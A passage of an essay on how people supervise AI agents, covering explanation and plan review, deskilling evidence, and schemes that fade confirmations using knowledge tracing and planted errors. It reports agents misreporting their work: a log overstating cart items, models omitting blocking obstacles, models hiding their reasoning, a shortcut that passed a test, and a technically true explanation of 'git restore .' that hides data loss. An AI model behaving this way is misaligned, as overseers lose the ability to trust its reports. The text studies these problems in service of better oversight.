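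For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, yellow question mark or red cross, and clicking on it showed the relevant evidence. Every participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table follow from the paper's accuracy and confidence averages.

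| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Correct answers rejected, of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Average time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when catching an error (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface helped participants find errors faster but didn't help them find more. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because participants rejected two fewer correct answers, a difference that could easily be chance. The largest effect in the study was that participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it than before. With 12 participants, all of these figures are rough.

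The ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met still got a green tick. An automated version might copy the agent's mistakes too. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which probably reduced the difference between the two interfaces. Few people would go to that trouble with an agent meant to save them time.

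The list of assumptions looks more promising. Participants praised it, and in the second study some used it to find errors. A user can immediately tell whether an assumption such as "you are not a Washington resident" is true, but the agent can't. The list also shows beginners what kinds of things an agent tends to assume, though nobody has tested whether they remember this on the next task.

### Plausible plans

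A plan explains what an agent intends to do. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single actions, but that doesn't show they can spot a bad plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) had 248 people use a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and booking flights. Some could edit the assistant's plans, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

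Three of the six plans had flaws. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, about 13% distrusted the flawed ones, and about the same share distrusted the sound ones. Taken at face value, this means they couldn't tell flawed plans from sound ones.

That is somewhat unfair to them, because a flawed plan could still work. The assistant completed the credit card task 78% of the time on its own, with a plan the researchers had marked down. The currency task is a clearer failure. Its plan put two trades into one step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed a trade unless someone split the step. Participants who could edit plans had learned this rule in a tutorial, yet the assistant completed both trades for only 10% to 13% of them.

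Editing also damaged plans that had nothing wrong with them. On the alarm task, the success rate was about 92% for people who had to accept the plan and 78% for those who could change it. Correcting single actions was more useful, at least on one task. The assistant often chose a travel itinerary that conflicted with the request, and people who could step in got a correct result about 22% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who couldn't. Taking part in both stages took more mental effort.

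The study by He and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than today's, and the researchers chose the tasks. People planning their own holiday would know what they wanted and might notice more. A stronger model would make fewer flawed plans, but those would probably look just as orderly. The researchers suspect that this orderliness misled people. The plans had numbered steps and covered most of the request, and one participant remarked that they "look nice". A teaching agent therefore has reason to state what each step will change, since a plan's layout doesn't show whether it will work.

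### Whether the explanation is true

In most of these experiments, the AI's explanation accurately described how it had reached its answer, and people still had trouble judging that answer. With agents, the explanation itself may be wrong. One participant in the first Magentic-UI study read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

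Omissions are harder to notice than false statements. Suppose the student's agent couldn't find the latest data, redrew the figures from an older file and reported that the figures were ready. Nothing in that report would prompt the student to check the data. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced such omissions. So a developer can make an agent more honest about its work without retraining the model, but a user still can't tell from a report whether it leaves something out.

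Comparing an agent's explanation with its visible reasoning, the working that a model writes out before it answers, is becoming a less dependable check. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The news site Transformer described an earlier evaluation by the institute in which GPT-6 Astra, without writing anything down, solved mathematics problems that would take a human expert about half an hour. The models may still write out their reasoning on many ordinary tasks, but a short, sensible piece of reasoning no longer shows that nothing else influenced the decision.

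Passi and Singh have a good objection to relying on agents for information about themselves, but it applies more to some statements than to others. A user can't verify an agent's reason for proposing a command, but can use other software to check what the command would do to their files. Explanations would be safer to rely on if they mostly described the effects of the agent's actions and gave the user a way to check them. Developers would have to want such explanations, and it's doubtful that they do if they reward an agent for whatever wins approval.

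### The same command, explained twice

The student's eighth prompt shows how much can depend on the wording. Suppose the agent proposes `git restore .` with this explanation:

> I'd like to return the project to a clean state before trying another approach. This is a standard git command, and it won't affect your project's recorded history.

Every statement in the agent's explanation is true, since the command is standard and the recorded history is safe. But that history doesn't include the student's morning of work, and a beginner could easily take the last sentence as a promise that nothing will be lost. The explanation gives the student a reason to approve the command without showing them anything they could check.

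The agent could instead have written:

> This will overwrite every edited file in this folder, and git can't bring back edits you haven't recorded. I have edited only `clean_data.py`. You can check by running `git status`. If it lists any other file as modified, I suggest refusing and asking me to reverse only my own edit.

The student runs `git status` and sees three modified files, though the explanation had led them to expect one. Like the route through the wall, the two extra names make the problem easy to see. The check takes a few seconds, and it would be worth spending 14 seconds on it even if only one action in 1,000 were this harmful. The list also comes from git, so the student doesn't have to trust the agent's account of what is in the folder.

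However, an agent that knows enough to write the second explanation could, and usually should, run `git status` itself, notice the other edits and choose a safer command. The danger is an agent that hasn't noticed the risk and would write something like the first explanation. One remedy is for the software to attach the warning and git's list of changed files to every command that discards edits, whatever the agent writes. The student would then only have to decide whether those edits were worth keeping.

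The second explanation might also teach something. `git reset --hard` discards unrecorded edits too, and a student who has learned to check `git status` first could avoid losing work to either command. But the student might follow the instructions and then forget them. The agent could ask which files the student expects to lose before showing the list, so that a wrong guess would be obvious right away. To test whether the lesson lasted, the agent could propose `git reset --hard` a week later in a copy of the project, without the warning, and record whether the student checked `git status` before approving.

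## Whether ordinary use builds or erodes the skill

Most people who supervise agents were never taught how, so whatever ability they have comes from using agents or from what they already knew. They may improve with experience, as they see where an agent goes wrong and learn when to step in. But Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the practice its supervisors need, which would mean their ability declines with use.

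Both predictions could be right, because they may concern different abilities. Supervising an agent takes skill at the task, such as reading a shell command; knowledge of the agent, such as knowing that it improvises when a repair fails; and a habit of checking. After six months, the student with the broken script might know the agent's quirks well, still not know what `git restore .` does, and have stopped reading the prompts.

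### What experienced users do differently

In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic compared users by how many sessions they had completed. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.)

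This could well reflect better judgement. People who had learned which tasks go wrong might leave the agent alone on the safe ones and stop it quickly on the others, whereas people who had merely become complacent would presumably approve more and interrupt less.

We might also see these figures if nobody had improved. They come from people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the following February had averaged about five a day. People who found the agent frustrating, or lost work because of it, may have given up long before that. Those who stayed may also have moved on to harder tasks, which need more input from the user, as Anthropic acknowledges. Since Claude Code then asked for approval by default, some of the rise in auto-approval may just come from people finding the setting they wanted.

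Turning approvals off also creates a need to interrupt, because users can no longer redirect the agent by refusing an action. Suppose people's judgement never changed, and interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns only because the share of sessions without approvals rose from 20% to 40%. If sessions have equal numbers of turns, people would have to interrupt 1% of turns when approving each action and 21% when not. A gap that wide seems unlikely, so the change of mode probably explains only part of the rise.

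Nobody checked whether the interruptions were right. When Anthropic had Claude sort them by reason, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, the category closest to catching an error. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. So how often a user interrupts isn't a reliable measure of how well they supervise.

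Usage records show people drawing on expertise they already have, but not whether they are gaining any. Fan (2026) calls this the "stock–formation gap" in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. The February data record what users did, which comes closest to measuring a habit of checking, but they don't test what users knew. *Looks Fine to Me* reports one of the few direct tests, which gives no sign of learning through use. Programmers who often delegated to agents were not detectably better at finding an agent's mistakes.

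### Knowing the subject

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines the outcomes of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, rated the user's expertise at that particular task on a five-point scale, and judged whether the user had achieved their goal. A session counted as a *verified success* if there was also hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved work that matched the request, or the user's explicit confirmation.

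Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. The gap persisted in sessions that ran into trouble, where novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices gave up on 19% of their troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

Expertise here meant knowing the subject. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if they told Claude exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce and noticed the case it mishandled. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counted as a beginner. Having a software job mattered much less than expertise. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

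The model judged expertise by how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. It used the same transcripts that showed how the sessions went, so users may have looked more expert because their sessions went smoothly. The large sample doesn't fix this. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month, which accounts for experts choosing different tasks but not for this possible bias.

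Verified success also differs from good oversight. In the fruit fly laboratory, the agent's shortcut passed the test, so that session could have counted as a verified success. The study measures whether people get agents to finish a job, including when the agent has visibly failed, but it provides little evidence about silent errors.

Because the study compares sessions and doesn't follow people over time, it can't show which prediction is right. But its findings make the question more important. If subject knowledge is what helps a supervisor most, people have mostly acquired it outside sessions with an agent. An agent that erodes this knowledge, or keeps newcomers from gaining it, would undermine its own supervision. More hopefully, most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working grasp of a subject may be enough.

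### Losing a skill that people already had

Medicine offers a rare chance to measure deskilling in real work. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced such a system. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. If the AI caused the drop, the doctors missed adenomas in about six more patients per hundred when they worked unaided after its arrival.

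But the review points out that nobody assigned patients or doctors at random. The patients or the season may have differed between the two periods, and detection may already have been falling. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for those they had recorded. The drop also came within three months, which seems fast for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have got used to a system that showed them where to look, and searched less carefully without it. That would be a change in their habit of checking, which we can't tell apart from a loss of skill by looking at the detection rate.

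A newer trial found no lasting decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of procedures in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

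| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than before. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear once the AI is gone, which would be little help to someone who uses an agent every day.

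The Norwegian trial also does not rule out a modest lasting loss of skill. Among the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase. That group's first and last phases were about 17 months apart, so these doctors might have been expected to improve with practice, and an unchanged detection rate could hide some erosion. By contrast, in a much smaller study of six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that those who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies on their own.

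Some parts of a skill may suffer more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even though many rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

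An agent's user needs the kind of skill the pilots had trouble with. The student has to keep track of which files have changed and notice when something doesn't fit, but doesn't need to type fast. However, Casner and colleagues had no record of how well the pilots had done years earlier, so some of them may never have been good at these tasks. The link with mind wandering suggests that staying mentally involved protects the skill, but pilots who are better at navigation may also find it easier to stay involved.

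### Never gaining the skill

The doctors and pilots had learned their work before automation took over some of it. Many new users of agents haven't, so research on learners is more relevant to them.

*Generative AI can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports the best-known trial. Nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey practised mathematics with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, with a tutoring version of it, or with only their usual materials. The tutoring version drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails generative AI can harm education*. During practice, the plain chatbot raised scores by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only their usual materials. The tutor largely prevented this loss, but its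 advantage in practice didn't carry over into the exam.

The trial measured skill at the task, but the students' behaviour also offers some evidence about checking. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the plain chatbot sometimes got problems wrong, and that students copied its flawed answers onto their practice sheets without understanding them. Using the chatbot didn't by itself teach them to question it.

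Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied the same question in programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 people who coded in Python at least weekly and had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

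The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. That is about 15 percentage points, though Shen and Tamkin report 17, as does a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group was not reliably faster either, because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The largest gap was on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code and were the quiz's closest match to supervising an agent. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned.

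Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
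| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had the assistant debug or check the code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, and the twelve in the bottom three averaged about 33%. The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the first twelve may already have been more curious or more able. Still, the last row should worry anyone hoping to learn by watching an agent work. Those four people spent the most time and encountered many problems, but the assistant solved the problems for them. A coding agent does the same whenever it runs a script, reads the error and tries again, as the student's agent did.

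### Newer trials, including one with an agent

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found a similar pattern among 55 students. Those with AI scored 89% on a coding assessment, compared with 69% for those without. On a retention test, the AI group scored 41% and the others 53%. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%. Since the gap barely changed, the AI users seem to have learned less rather than forgotten faster. Twelve of the 29 AI users couldn't recall a single line of the code, compared with one of the 26 others.

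These trials used chatbots, which still leave people to move code around and run it. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested an agent that edited the code directly. They had 54 computer science students build a web game based on tic-tac-toe, either with the agent or with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The students then answered questions about their own code and added features to it without the agent.

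Students who used the agent built better games in less time but understood their code much less well. With the agent, their knowledge of web programming no longer predicted how good their first version was, because nearly everyone did well, but it still predicted how well they understood the result. When they had to add features, they did about as well as the others. Balepur and colleagues argue that better starting code made up for their weaker understanding, since they did worse at this than chatbot users whose first versions were equally good. But a chatbot user who produced equally good code without an agent was probably a stronger programmer, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

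Students who reviewed the agent's edits more carefully understood more. Seven who accepted changes file by file got 78% of the questions right, while six who let changes through by sending the next prompt got 62%. The careful reviewers had also scored higher on the opening quiz (71% against 60%), so reviewing may not have caused the difference. Even the careful reviewers understood less on average than the chatbot users, who had written the code themselves. Some students said they saw no reason to review the code because they could look at the finished page, and one rarely reviewed it despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run".

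The trial is good evidence that the agent's users knew less about their code, but weaker evidence that they would have been worse at catching a bad edit. Some questions tested whether students remembered which functions their code contained. These favour students who typed the code themselves, and a supervisor can always look up the answer. For other questions, students saw a piece of the code and had to predict how the page would behave if the code were changed. That is much closer to judging an agent's proposed edit, and it was the only type of question on which the agent's users were not clearly worse.

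### Why AI sometimes helps people learn

Not every trial finds a loss. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they also wrote somewhat better essays unaided.

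The instructions explain much of the difference between this result and the others. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn and that tests would follow, and most students used all the time they had. Students with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as they could. Balepur and colleagues didn't tell participants that questions about the code would follow. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, students without AI spent nearly twice as long on one task as those with it (11.4 minutes against 5.9), so they had more time to learn as well as more reason to think.

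People normally use agents to get something done. The student wants the figures redrawn, nobody will set a test, and any time the agent saves will go to other work. These conditions are much closer to those of the trials that found a loss.

What people ask the AI to do also matters. Contractor and Reyes read students' conversations and found that 61% of AI users had worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, while 9% had it do the work for them. In the first session, the second group wrote much better essays than students without AI, but a week later, when they wrote alone, they no longer did. These students chose how to use the AI, but other researchers have randomly assigned people to different ways of using the same AI. In four of the six such experiments that Contractor and Reyes found, steering people towards doing more of the thinking raised their later scores. In Bastani and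 colleagues' trial, for example, students who used the tutor scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those who used the plain chatbot.

The other two experiments suggest that designing an agent to teach doesn't guarantee that its users will learn more. In one, people learned no more from a specially designed tutor than from ordinary ChatGPT. In the other, written guidance got students to paste fewer questions into the AI but didn't improve their exam scores. An agent might likewise get its user to click through fewer prompts without teaching them anything.

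Experience at work may also help people who already know the job the most. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of patent lawyers in which senior lawyers who had used an AI drafting assistant later did better work without it, but junior lawyers did not. Senior lawyers can learn by comparing the AI's draft with what they would have written, but junior lawyers often can't, just as the student can't tell whether the agent's repair was good.

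### What ordinary use could still teach

Almost all of these trials measured skill at the task. None followed beginners through months with an agent and tested whether they became better at predicting its mistakes or kept checking its work. The prediction that people learn to supervise through use is most plausible for knowledge of the agent. The student will probably notice within weeks, for example, if the agent tends to change more files than it needs to. But the trials leave this part of the prediction largely untested.

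Even so, knowing the agent can't fully replace knowing the subject. A user who has learned that an agent sometimes discards files still has to recognise a command that does so. In the trials, people gained that kind of understanding mainly by solving problems themselves or by asking questions until the answer made sense, and an agent removes much of the need to do either. The agent could restore some of that need. When the student's script first fails, it could show the error message and ask what the student thinks went wrong before offering its own diagnosis. That might take only a minute, though a student in a hurry will want the agent to just fix the script.

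## How confirmations could fade with demonstrated skill

A student in a hurry might tolerate an agent's questions if they stopped once the student knew the answers. Teachers often withdraw help in this way, but they can usually see how well a pupil is doing, while an agent mostly sees its user click "yes".

### A fading scheme

The first step would be to sort actions by how much harm they could do and whether the user could reverse them.

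| | The user can reverse it | The user can't reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm | Never ask (editing a file whose old version git has recorded) | Ask at first, then fade (clearing a log that nobody is likely to need) |
| Serious harm | Ask at first, then fade (changing a setting on a shared server, with a working undo) | Always ask (emailing a customer) |

The same command can belong in different cells. `git restore .` is harmless in a folder without unrecorded edits but would have destroyed the student's morning of work. If the agent copied the edited files first, the student could undo the command, and making a copy takes less effort than teaching someone to catch the mistake.

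Next, the software would estimate the user's skill at judging each kind of action, such as deleting files, installing software or sending data to another computer. An overall score could mislead because skill at catching one kind of error may not carry over to another, as in the spacecraft experiment.

The estimate would determine how often the agent asks. With a beginner, the agent might explain every consequential action of a given kind and ask for confirmation. As the estimate rose, the agent would drop the explanation, then ask about a random one in five of these actions, and eventually only list them at the end of the task. If the user approved a wrong action, the agent would show them what they had missed and go back a stage for that kind of action.

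### Help that beginners need and experts don't

Educational psychologists have found that teaching methods that help beginners can stop working, or even do harm, as learners become more proficient. They call this the *expertise reversal effect*. One explanation is that experts have to compare the extra guidance with what they already know, which takes attention away from the problem. A line explaining `git restore .` helps the student in the first week. A year later, it is one more thing to read on every prompt, and the student may learn to skip all the text beside the command, even when some of it is important.

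Withdrawing help too early also causes problems. Researchers call the problem of how much help to give or withhold the *assistance dilemma*. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, a page from a research centre on learning, describes a dispute between people who favour direct instruction and people who favour discovery. LearnLab expects neither side to win, because the best level of help depends on the goal of the lesson and on what the learner already knows. An agent's user also has work to finish, and could lose files while struggling with a real command, whereas a pupil struggling with an algebra problem loses a few minutes.

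There are good theoretical reasons to adapt help to the learner, but the measured benefit may be small. *Personalization through adaptivity or adaptability?* (Chernikova, Sommerhoff and colleagues, 2025) combined studies of university students who learned complex skills in simulations, mostly in medicine. Students learned about equally well whether the system adapted its help to them (an average gain of 0.98 standard deviations, from 25 studies) or gave everyone the same help (0.92, from 100 studies). Those who chose their own help gained 0.75. None of the differences between the three groups was statistically significant.

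So giving every new user the same fixed course might work nearly as well as tracking each person. But this compares results from different studies, and many of the systems may have adapted badly. There is also weak evidence that beginners shouldn't have full control over the help they get. Among students with little prior knowledge, those who chose their own help gained 0.27 when the order of tasks was fixed, compared with 0.92 for those whose help the system adapted, though the lower figure comes from only two studies.

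### Estimating skill from right and wrong answers

Bayesian knowledge tracing is a standard method tutoring software uses to decide when a learner is ready to move on. *Learning meets Assessment* (2018) describes how the software keeps a running estimate of whether a student has mastered a skill and uses it to choose the next problem. *Knowledge Tracing* (2022), a survey of such methods, says the basic version treats each skill as either learned or unlearned. A student may still slip on a learned skill or guess correctly on an unlearned one.

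Let *p* be the current probability that the user has learned to catch a certain kind of error, *s* the chance of a slip and *g* the chance of a lucky guess. After the user catches an error, the estimate becomes

*p′* = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*]

and after a miss it becomes

*p′* = *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)]

The software then allows for the chance *t* that the user learned the skill from that example, by adding (1 − *p′*)*t*.

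Suppose a new user has a 20% chance of already having the skill, *s* and *t* are both 10%, and *g* is 14%, about how often Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. Catching one error raises the estimate from 20% to 65%, catching a second raises it to 93%, and catching a third raises it to 99%. If the user misses the third error instead, the estimate drops back to 65%. The software could fade the prompts when the estimate passes 95% and bring them back when it falls below, say, 80%.

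The basic version assumes that students never forget a skill. *StanBKT* (2026) describes a version with a fifth number, the chance that a student loses the skill between questions. A fading scheme would need something like it, because users who rarely see prompts get little practice.

### What an approval reveals

Knowledge tracing needs questions that skilled and unskilled people would answer differently. A permission prompt for a correct action is a very poor question for this purpose, because the right answer is yes and careless users say yes to everything. If a skilled user wrongly refuses 2% of good actions and a careless user refuses none, each approval is slight evidence of carelessness. If a user is equally likely to be skilled or careless at the start, the chance that they are skilled falls to about 12% after they approve 100 good actions in a row. A skilled user who never refused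 a good action would have the same record as a careless one until the agent made a mistake.

The same problem affects a scheme that promotes the agent instead of the user. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026), of the company Pheo, propose that an agent should earn its autonomy one task at a time. The agent first only observes. It then produces drafts that a person reviews in full, then work that the person approves before it takes effect, and finally it acts alone while the person handles exceptions.

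After the observation period, the agent can start drafting as soon as a person authorises it. For each later promotion, the person's *correction rate*, the share of outputs they had to correct, must be below a fixed limit and lower than it was three batches earlier. If the organisation has a validated automatic quality score, enough outputs must pass that too. A person must then authorise the promotion. The agent is demoted automatically if, for instance, the correction rate rises too high.

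The correction rate mixes up the agent's performance with the reviewer's. If the agent gets a share *e* of its outputs wrong, and the reviewer has a catch rate *H* and a false alarm rate *F*, then

correction rate = *eH* + (1 − *e*)*F*

Suppose an agent is wrong 10% of the time and its reviewer never raises a false alarm. At first the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, so the correction rate is 8%. A few weeks later the reviewer is skimming and catches only 20%, so the correction rate falls to 2%. If the limit is 3%, the agent now meets both conditions, though it hasn't improved and the rate fell only because the reviewer missed more errors. The rule as written would also hold back an agent that needed no corrections in either batch, because the first condition requires the rate to fall.

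Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. They say organisations must monitor the reviewer's engagement and recommend "periodic seeded checks", but their promotion formula includes no measure of engagement. The automatic quality score would help if it were good enough, and the human authorisation would help if it came from someone other than the inattentive reviewer. Their pilot tested whether changing the agent's method restored quality on unfamiliar topics, but it didn't test the promotion rule. It used 40 to 60 prompts per condition and had a model judge the outputs.

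Mitchell and colleagues suggest another sign of attention, which is whether people ask for more information when the stakes rise. They reason that a reviewer who has stopped asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. Watching for questions adds no work for the user, but an expert may not need to ask, and a beginner can ask many questions and still approve the wrong thing. The software therefore has to show users errors to test whether they catch them.

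### Planted errors in airport screening

Airports have had the same problem for decades, because screeners who search bags by X-ray almost never see a bomb. Many airports use *threat image projection*, in which the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The machine notifies screeners when they find a planted image, miss one, or raise an alarm on a bag that didn't contain one (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

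The method is meant to keep screeners alert as well as measure their performance, since people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. Once a screener finds the planted image, the machine removes it and the screener has to inspect the same bag again. An agent's software could copy this by showing a wrong command in the prompt, revealing after the user answers that it was a test, and then asking about the real command. As in Anthropic's experiment, approving the planted command would do no damage.

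Until recently, it was uncertain whether such tests measure real skill. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The machines added an image to 2.9% of bags. It compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who were one standard deviation better at finding planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

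So planted errors can show who is better at the real task, but they make everyone look better than they are. Screeners caught 79% of the smuggled items and a higher share of the planted images. This may be partly because many planted images look wrong. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that 34% of planted images rated for realism had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene. The figure was 8% for items inside a bag and 65% for items among loose objects in a tray, where a weapon might sit somewhere nobody would put it.

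A planted shell command could look just as out of place. A command to delete the whole disk in the middle of a plotting task would be easy to catch, so catching it would be little evidence that the student could catch `git restore .`. Good planted errors would have to fit the user's files. The agent's past mistakes would be a good source for them.

Planted errors also become less informative over time. The screeners' average score rose to around 90% over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had just learned to recognise the images. Scores that high also made it harder to tell screeners apart. For 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between people, each screener had to see 93 images in the first six months and 189 in the last six. For 90% of the variation, the level the researchers consider ideal when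 a score has consequences for the person, the number rose from 357 to 728, which was more than any screener saw in the last six months.

### The cost of testing people with false errors

Screeners know that testing is part of their job, but an agent's user has other work to do. Planted errors also make the agent seem less reliable than it is. If one real action in 1,000 is wrong and the software plants an error in one prompt in 50, there are 20 planted errors for every real one. A user who notices a dangerous command would be right to think it is probably a test. They might approve it to save time, knowing that approving a test does no harm, and one time in 21 the danger would be real. If users have to pass the tests before the prompts fade, they have a reason to refuse, but only until they have passed.

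Tests also carry the opposite risk of making people less careful. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the machine indicates that it contained no planted image. An agent's user might similarly relax after catching a test, just when the real command appears.

The results also record a person's failures. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. An employer might want to do the same with staff who use agents, which is the kind of reuse Mitchell and colleagues worry about. Storing the estimate on the user's own computer and using it only to set the prompts would reduce this risk, though an employer who owns the computer could still read it.

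### How many errors it takes

Suppose the agent may ask less often once there is a 95% chance that the user catches more than 80% of errors of a certain kind. Before any tests, assume that every catch rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If the user then catches *n* errors in a row, the probability that their catch rate exceeds 80% is

1 − 0.8^(*n* + 1)

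Twelve catches in a row give 94.5% and thirteen give 95.6%, so the user needs thirteen. If one prompt in 1,000 contains a real error and nobody plants any, that takes about 13,000 prompts. With one planted error in every 50 prompts, it takes about 650, or about six and a half working weeks at 20 prompts a day.

Knowledge tracing needed only three catches in the earlier example because it assumed that users catch either 90% of errors or 14%. That assumption allows a quick decision, but it would pass many mediocre users. Someone who catches 60% of errors has a 22% chance of catching three in a row and about a 0.1% chance of catching thirteen in a row.

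But requiring thirteen catches in a row is hard on good users. Someone who catches 90% of errors has only about a 25% chance of doing it (0.9¹³). It is fairer to let users make up for a miss with more catches. The table shows how many planted errors it takes to reach the same 95% confidence.

| Errors missed | Planted errors needed in total | Prompts, at one planted error in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 650 |
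| One | 21 | 1,050 |
| Two | 29 | 1,450 |

If users pass as soon as they reach any of these rows, the person who catches 90% of errors has about a 52% chance of passing by the 29th planted error. Someone who catches exactly 80%, and so just falls short, has about a 10% chance.

Even these numbers may be too optimistic. Anthropic's testers caught about 14% of dangerous commands, so there is little reason to think a new user's catch rate is as likely to be 90% as 10%. With a prior that averages 14% (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 6), the user would need 44 catches in a row, or 2,200 prompts. Counting only after some lessons could justify a more optimistic prior, if there were evidence that the lessons worked.

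These figures are for one kind of action. Testing four kinds separately would take at least 2,600 prompts, or about half a year at 20 a day.

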